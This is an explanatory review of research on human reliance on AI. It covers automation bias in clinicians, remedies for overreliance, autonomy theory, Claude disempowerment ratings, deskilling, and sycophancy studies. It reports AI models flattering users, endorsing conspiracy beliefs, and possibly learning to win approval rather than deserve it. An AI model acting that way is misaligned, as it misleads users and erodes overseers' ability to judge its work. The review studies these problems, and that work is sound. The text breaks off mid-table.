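| Experiment | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (359 people) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without rewards | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

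In the first experiment, people consulted the AI on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without AI (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

The 79.8% figure overstates the AI's influence. The AI's wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, and people without AI got more than half the questions wrong. Someone who already believed the ball cost ten cents would have counted as following the AI. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

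The experiment also cannot distinguish people who examined the AI's explanation and found it convincing from people who copied its answer. Because the AI was right about half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51%, slightly better than people without it. The worrying result is that they were poor at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a different problem, that people become less willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

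In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a later experiment, access to AI raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Showing the AI's answer automatically had much the same effect as letting people request it. People declined 35% of the time without the AI's answer and 1% of the time with it.

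Small financial stakes helped somewhat. When people with AI gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, they asked for the AI's advice less often and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41% of the time.

These participants weren't necessarily careless. They had no warning that the questions had been chosen so that the AI would get them wrong, and several newer models answered most of them correctly. It is normally sensible to treat an answer from a usually reliable source as knowledge. But the experiments show that people were more confident when an answer was available, whether or not they could check it.

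### Doctors and wrong advice

Experts also miss many errors, even though they should be better placed to spot them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

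Doctors who received only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. About 70% of the doctors chose to look at the recommendations.

The trial shows that training didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong recommendations, but it can't show whether training helped, because no untrained doctors took part. Every doctor had access to AI, so the lower score could partly reflect the loss of three useful recommendations rather than harm from three bad ones. A study of 223 health professionals suggests that bad recommendations do cause harm. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly below their unaided level, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

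Experience only partly protects people from relying on wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital would probably stop using an AI that was wrong this often, so we can't infer from these results how many cancers radiologists miss in practice.

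Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This doesn't show that they caught its mistakes, because a doctor could accept one dangerous suggestion in a hundred without leaving a visible pattern in the notes.

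### Why people miss the errors

A wrong answer from an AI usually reads as well as a right one. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. A muddled explanation can be a warning that a human writer doesn't understand the subject, but people largely lose that warning with AI.

People also take citations as proof. A footnote shows at most that a source exists, and readers have to open the source to learn whether it supports the claim. Even accurate citations don't show that an answer addresses the right question, as Wen and colleagues found when they tested research agents. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. Reading the evidence may make people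 more sceptical, or sceptical people may be more likely to read it.

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. If Ana first reads that the courier caused the delays, she will probably search the records for the courier's mistakes and may never look at how late her own shop sent the parcels. She may be even less careful if she already suspected the courier. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

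Time pressure makes people less accurate when the AI is wrong, though perhaps not by making them more deferential. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Among people who used the AI at least twice, the time limit reduced accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong from 20.4% to 12.1%. But it also reduced accuracy on a question without AI, from 46.9% to 32.6%, and people followed wrong advice about as often with the limit as without it. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found more surrender to the AI under time pressure, but the estimate was very imprecise. The simplest explanation is that people in a hurry are worse at working out the answer themselves.

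Rare errors are the hardest cause of overreliance to remove, because errors become rarer as AI improves. Suppose Ana needs two minutes to check an answer. If the agent is wrong once in five answers, she finds an error every ten minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong once in 50, finding one takes 100 minutes, and most people would give up long before that. People stop checking permission prompts for the same reason, since nearly every request is harmless. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists this decline in vigilance among the ways human-AI pairs can fail.

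Zhu and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people can adapt to a system that always fails in the same way, but not to one that fails at random. If Ana's agent got only foreign addresses wrong, she could check just those.

### When deferring is the better choice

People can also rely on AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American doctors on written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

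The doctors got little from a tool that could have helped them a lot. They may have rejected good advice, or they may never have received it because they typed in only part of a case, as some people did in the study by Bean and colleagues.

As AI improves, underreliance lowers accuracy more. In the worked example, the AI is right in 24 of the 38 cases (63%) where it and the person disagree and one of them is right. Suppose a better model gets 95 of the 100 questions right, again with independent errors. It would then be right in 89% of such disagreements. If the person still switches in 75% of the cases where the AI is right and keeps their answer in 50% of the cases where they are right, the pair scores about 90. That is 20 points better than the person alone but five points worse than accepting every AI answer. Even someone who never gave up a right answer would need to accept at least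 88% of the AI's corrections to reach 95.

Someone who can't tell when such an AI is wrong should therefore accept its answers. The news report *research finds ai users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to llms* (2026) quotes Shaw and Nave as saying that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and could make sense with a statistically superior system. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) raises the same possibility for medicine, citing comparisons in which AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and choosing treatments.

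This argument holds only if we know that the AI is better at the task in question. An AI with a high average score may still do badly on the cases that one person handles. People may also have information that the AI lacks. If Ana remembers that a flood closed the courier's depot in March, she has a good reason to overrule the agent about March, however accurate it usually is. An AI that makes fewer errors could also do more damage if its errors are more serious.

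These objections support overruling a better AI only for a specific reason, such as a fact it didn't have, and not because its answer feels wrong. Over time, people who always defer may also lose the ability to notice when they shouldn't.

### Which remedies work, and what they cost

Researchers have tested several ways to help people reject wrong answers without rejecting right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) added written explanations to an AI's advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4.

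*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a display of uncertainty with 72 doctors, who saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared explanations with designs that made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it.

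The studies measured different things, so the sizes of the effects in this table aren't directly comparable. The last row comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 2.1 to 3.8 points more appropriate reliance, but no more rejection of wrong advice (37.7%, compared with 40.0% without it) | More to read |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 7.2 points more accurate than with a diagnosis and little or no explanation | About 189 words to read instead of 63 |
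| Displayed uncertainty | 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning | Three other AI models have to assess each recommendation |
| Answering first, waiting or asking | Less overreliance than with explanations | People gave the most effective designs the worst ratings |
| Rewards and feedback | People rejected 42.3% of wrong answers instead of 20.0% | Someone has to know the right answers |

Explanations are the most popular remedy for overreliance, but one of the least dependable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they didn't help people reject wrong advice, so the gain must have come from people accepting right advice more often. This helps with underreliance, but not overreliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples led people to switch to right advice more often than explanations that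 listed features, but people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. But GPT-4 also gave more right diagnoses when asked to reason step by step (80%, compared with 75% for plain answers), so these radiologists had better advice to follow. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with the plain answers (25% to 31%). The accuracy advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI was right, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

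A third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, was the worst at preventing overreliance. Radiologists who saw it accepted the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. The list may have made it look as if the alternatives had already been considered and found less likely.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) suggests showing supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low. This makes sense because explanations seem to make people more willing to accept advice, which helps only those who accept too little of it.

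The traffic light is more promising because it shows people which answers to check. Its score averaged assessments by three other AI models, so it was more a second opinion than a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The 7.6-point gain is moderately good evidence, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about one to 14 points. The trial tested the light together with the benchmark figure, so it can't show how much each contributed. The method will probably fail when all the models make the same mistake, and a green light could then make people even less likely to check.

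Answering first addresses the cause more directly, since people can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen. It also gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. But they have to do the work they hoped to delegate, which helps explain the poor ratings. The drawback of waiting is more obvious, since a 30-second delay on each of Ana's 40 refund requests would add 20 minutes, and she might spend them looking at her phone instead of thinking about the requests. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction has little reason to adopt either design.

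People given rewards and immediate feedback rejected wrong answers more than twice as often, and accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2%, compared with 87.6%). No other remedy in the table clearly improved both. Yet people still followed most of the wrong answers, and outside a laboratory they seldom learn immediately whether they were right. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, could provide some of that feedback at work, but staff would have to spend time looking for them.

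The stronger remedies take time and use up goodwill, so it makes sense to save them for claims that could do real harm. Ana doesn't need to work out every delivery date herself. She could write down who she thinks caused the delays before she opens the draft, and call the courier if only the agent's evidence changes her mind.

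## When an assistant shapes beliefs, values and choices

Suppose Ana asks an assistant whether she was wrong to quarrel with her brother over who should care for their mother. She can't settle this by checking facts alone, because the answer depends partly on what she values. The assistant can influence her without getting any facts wrong, and philosophers disagree about when such influence reduces a person's autonomy.

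### Three accounts of autonomy

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that what distinguishes people is that they have desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts, one who hates his craving and one who is glad to have it. Both take the drug, but only the first acts against what he really wants. Gerald Dworkin used a similar idea to describe autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them in light of deeper values.

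On this view, an assistant that persuades Ana to apologise leaves her autonomy intact if she stands by the apology when she thinks it over. But a manipulator can also influence what she concludes when she reflects. After a year of flattery, Ana might see no need to apologise to anyone and, on reflection, be proud of that attitude.

In other accounts, autonomy therefore depends partly on how a person came to have their motives. In his early work, Dworkin required that people's approval of their own motives not come from manipulation or deception. John Christman proposed asking whether a person would reject a desire if they saw how they had acquired it.

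Joseph Raz held that autonomy requires an adequate range of options and does not depend only on the person's mind. Marina Oshana argued that it also depends on social standing, so someone whose life other people control lacks autonomy even if she is content.

| What the assistant does | Endorsement on reflection | Motives free of manipulation | Options and social standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what full-time care involves, and Ana changes her mind | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
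| Flatters Ana until she sees no need to apologise | Acceptable if she stands by that view | Unacceptable | Acceptable unless it isolates her from people she depends on |
| Writes an apology at her request, which she reads and sends | Acceptable if it says what she means | Acceptable | Acceptable, since she could write her own |
| Secretly lists only care homes that pay its maker | Acceptable if she is happy with her choice | Unacceptable | Unacceptable if it leaves her too few good options |

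### How an AI model rated 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of such influence in real conversations. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. This definition leaves out Raz's requirement that people have enough options, so a prisoner with hardly any could still count as empowered.

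Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince the person that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which they call reality distortion. In value judgment distortion, the person knows the facts but gives in to pressure to put economic needs ahead of the nature they care about. In action distortion, the person still values the forest but lets the assistant write a public comment that doesn't reflect their position, because they are short of time.

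A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment potential, the risk of a conversation having one of these effects. They took nearly 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe".

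For value judgments, occasionally asking for Claude's opinion counted as mild. Regularly asking it to judge right and wrong counted as moderate, and trusting only its ethical guidance counted as severe. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked at the time of the study, published these approximate rates:

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
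| Reality distortion | Claude confirms that the user is the target of a conspiracy | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | Claude calls the user's partner "toxic" and says to leave | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | Claude scripts the user's romantic messages word for word | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The overall rates are low partly because many people use Claude for programming, where the risk is small. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%), roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development.

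In the conversations with reality distortion potential, Claude seldom invented facts and more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed. Many users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?" and accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that people gave up their judgment voluntarily. On Christman's account, their conclusions may still not be autonomous, because a user who learned that Claude had merely echoed her might no longer accept her own conclusion.

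The ratings show where the risk is concentrated more reliably than how common it is. On 50 conversations that a person also rated, Claude gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, though coming within one level isn't difficult on a four-level scale. The severe reality distortion figure represents about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Claude Opus rated. If Claude Opus wrongly marked one in 200 of the conversations it rated as severe, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. The initial filter also made errors in the other direction, missing about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test.

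### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues compare an assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own health. This control gives the doctor the potential to disempower the patient, but a good doctor uses it to help. Similarly, if Claude writes all of Ana's messages to her brother and each one says what she means, the conversation could receive a high rating for disempowerment potential even though her actions match her values.

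The researchers also looked for signs that people had been affected. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but none of actual value judgment distortion. Some users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Others regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring comment.

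Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a minimum, because people who regret a message may never go back and tell Claude. This is reasonable, but they checked the ratings of actual harm against only a handful of examples. Regret is also ambiguous evidence, because people also regret messages they write themselves. Researchers would need to know whether people regret Claude's drafts more often than their own.

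### Higher approval and an unexplained rise

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

Users gave ratings well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them gave above-average ratings, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that relied on ratings to find harm would miss some of the worst cases.

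In the same data, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise was spread over several months.

The rise could also come from a change in what people choose to rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints that Claude failed at a task. If a better model halves the complaints, 750 rated conversations remain. The share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.7%, although there are still 50 of them. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues can't tell how much each contributed, so the rise doesn't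 show that newer models are more disempowering.

### Writing assistants that shift opinions

Experiments can show what people would have believed without the assistant, which records of conversations can't. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

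People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good for society. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, so they weren't simply accepting its suggestions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, whether the assistant favoured or opposed social media. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

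Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again with 2,582 people in two experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, GPT-3.5 suggested arguments for standardised testing in schools. Participants' opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so new information can't explain the whole shift.

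The second experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand. People who wrote with the assistant shifted towards its side on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, while people who wrote without it did not. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it immediately afterwards.

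These experiments used deliberately biased assistants, so they show what a biased tool can do rather than what ordinary autocomplete does. They also measured opinions only shortly after people finished writing. Nobody knows whether the shift would fade within a week or grow with daily use.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how a biased assistant can influence people who think carefully. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. If Ana asks for help with a letter about her mother's care, she might sincerely endorse every argument it suggests for a care home and never consider hiring a nurse. On Frankfurt's account, there is little wrong with this, because she endorses her reasons. Christman's account could support an objection, especially if someone had chosen the suggestions to steer her.

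### Flattery that people prefer

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In another set of statements, they approved of 47% of the actions, which included lying and forging a signature.

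Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of flattery on 2,405 people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

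| Experiment | Belief in being right, with flattery | Willingness to make amends, with flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

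People who received flattery rated the answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live conversations, they also reported 8% to 9% more trust in the chatbot and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. A friendly tone did not change how right people thought they were. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

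The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism rather than with balanced advice. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in the live experiment they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. A balanced chatbot might have effects anywhere between these two, and people might like it much more than the critical one. Nobody had independently established who was right in the real conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have misled some people too.

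The researchers measured these effects right after a single conversation. They recorded what people intended to do about their real conflicts, but not whether anyone later apologised.

### How training on approval could encourage flattery

Developers commonly train assistants with a preference model, a program that learns from people's choices between answers and predicts which they would like better. The assistant then learns to give answers that the model scores highly. Most of people's choices record what they liked at the time, before they could find out whether the advice was good.

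Suppose 55 out of 100 people prefer an answer in which the assistant tells Ana she was right, and 45 prefer one in which it asks how her brother sees it. A preference model trained on these choices will give the flattering answer a slightly higher score. An assistant that always picks the highest-scoring answer will then flatter her every time, even though nearly half preferred the alternative. Actual training is less extreme, but it can still turn a small preference among people into a strong tendency in the assistant.

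In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal keeping flattery in check.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would have a similar effect. They created 360 conversations that were likely to prompt disempowering answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. They had the preference model choose the best answer from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among its choices barely changed as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the model favoured such answers.

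This counts against the idea that training on preferences always makes assistants more disempowering, but it isn't very reassuring, because the preference model didn't reduce the share either. The conversations were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### Do people simply want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a "robust human desire to defer" may also explain the high ratings. Deferring need not reduce autonomy. On Dworkin's account, Ana can decide on reflection that a nurse knows more about dementia than she does, and follow the nurse's advice for that reason. She remains in charge as long as she chose the adviser for reasons she accepts and can change her mind. Sharma and colleagues also say that deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that don't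 fit the person's values.

One of their test conversations shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. At one in the afternoon, a user is overwhelmed, hasn't eaten and has a report due, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but ends by asking what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14, and the researchers' grader classed the first as supporting disempowerment. But the user asked for a decision and got a sensible one, so it is hard to see what autonomy they lost.

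Better evidence could help to separate informed deference from distorted judgment:

| Test | Expected result if people knowingly defer | Expected result if the assistant distorts their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people again some weeks later | They regret these decisions no more than ones they made alone | They regret them more |
| Tell people beforehand how often the assistant sides with its users | They still choose it | Many choose a different assistant |
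| Record people's values first, then compare them with their decisions | The decisions fit the values | The decisions move towards the assistant's position |

Each test has limits. Asking people about regret won't reveal false beliefs they still hold, so researchers would also have to check the facts. Values can change for good reasons, such as Ana learning what full-time care involves.

The evidence suggests that both explanations are right in different cases. People who ask for a plan when they are exhausted probably know they are deferring. But many of the people the AI flattered in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described it as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently didn't realise that it was designed to side with them. The people in the autocomplete experiments hadn't asked for advice, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

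### What developers have changed

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test new models for flattery before releasing them. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next but has not disappeared. It also says reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because users themselves often ask for verdicts and scripts.

Anthropic's safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss a pattern that builds up over weeks. The company suggests studying how individual users' conversations develop, and teaching people to recognise when they are handing over their judgment. Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, which is a reason to doubt that teaching alone will work. Following users over time would require a company to keep and analyse more of their most private conversations.

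Sharma and colleagues propose training preference models on how people fare in the long run and having the assistant check in with users from time to time. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, suggest showing several AI personas at once, because they think a single voice narrows people's beliefs. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* similarly objects that conversational interfaces can make complex trade-offs look settled. With several personas, Ana could see one defend her and another defend her brother. This could widen the range of ideas she considers, unless the personas all have the same blind spots because they run on the same company's model.

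These are proposals, and Anthropic hasn't reported whether any change to Claude has reduced disempowerment potential itself. Outside researchers could help find out, but they usually can't see private conversations. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three external institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data with the privacy-preserving tool that Sharma and colleagues used.

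## Lost practice, lost skill and dependence

Suppose Ana's agent has handled the shop's refunds for a year, and she has hardly looked at one. Then a customer raises a dispute that the agent can't resolve, so it passes the case to her. She has to remember the returns policy, work out what the agent has already promised and decide what is fair. This would have been easy when she handled every refund herself.

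### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. But people learn to handle the rare, difficult cases by doing the routine work, which the machine now does.

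An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched the automatic controls for a long time may have become a beginner again. When the output swings, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own corrections. They also take over only when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

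Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in during a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

The better the machine works, the less practice people get. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

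Some of this account comes from experiments, which found, for example, that even motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. But the paper doesn't measure how quickly an expert's skill fades.

### Does supervising an agent wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents create the same irony, and that the damage could then spread to the agents themselves. Some steps of their argument have much better evidence than others.

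| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| People who delegate a task get less practice at it and become worse at judging the work | Studies of people using AI, few of whom were supervising agents |
| People who watch instead of acting lose track of what the system is doing | Mainly research on aviation and industrial control, plus developers' own accounts |
| They approve the agent's actions with less scrutiny | Developers' accounts and research on the shortcuts they take |
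| Developers train agents on these approvals, so the agents get better at winning approval than at deserving it | No direct data; an inference from research on flattery and similar problems |

The third step combines fatigue and loss of skill, which need different remedies. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A tired person may recover after a break, but someone who has lost a skill over several months needs to practise it again.

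In the last step, a tired supervisor would approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. The developer would count the approval as a success, so training would favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next supervisor would find it even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and it is plausible because people rate flattering answers highly. But the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested didn't come to favour disempowering answers, so training on approval may not always have this effect.

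Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people can read a search result before using it, whereas supervising an agent means following a long plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. These difficulties may make adapting hard, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt, and experienced users of Claude Code have already changed how they supervise it.

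Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that people need good judgment to use an explanation and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. Explanations have a poor record of reducing overreliance, which supports their view.

The last objection they address is that well-aligned models won't need supervision. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human preferences won't produce them if people approve things they haven't examined. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which makes human feedback less effective at correcting the models. But this also weakens their own argument, because fewer careless human approvals would then enter training.

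### Good results with AI can hide a lack of skill

Ana could forget how to do the shop's accounts, and a trainee she hires might never learn. Both could still produce faultless accounts as long as the agent worked. Deskilling covers both the loss of a skill and the failure to acquire it, but researchers can detect neither if they only test people while they have AI help. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) therefore separates what people produce with AI from changes in their unaided ability.

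Students can perform better with AI while learning less. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A third group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. This is some of the strongest evidence that AI can prevent people from gaining a skill, because the versions were assigned at random.

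### Learning to program with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among working programmers. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could get help from GPT-4o, which was able to write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17%). They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions to the AI. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding errors in code, a skill people need when they supervise a coding agent. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, so they had more practice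 at fixing them.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have chosen the better ones. The session lasted only about an hour, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a week of using the library at work.

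### How much is lost effort?

In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used the AI got 57% of the last three right, while the others got 74%.

That comparison was unfair because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. In a second experiment, they used a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude, which left 585 people. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% for people who'd had AI and 77% for those who hadn't). People who'd had AI also skipped slightly more problems, but chance could easily explain that difference.

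Liu and colleagues then compared people according to how they said they had used the AI:

| Use of AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
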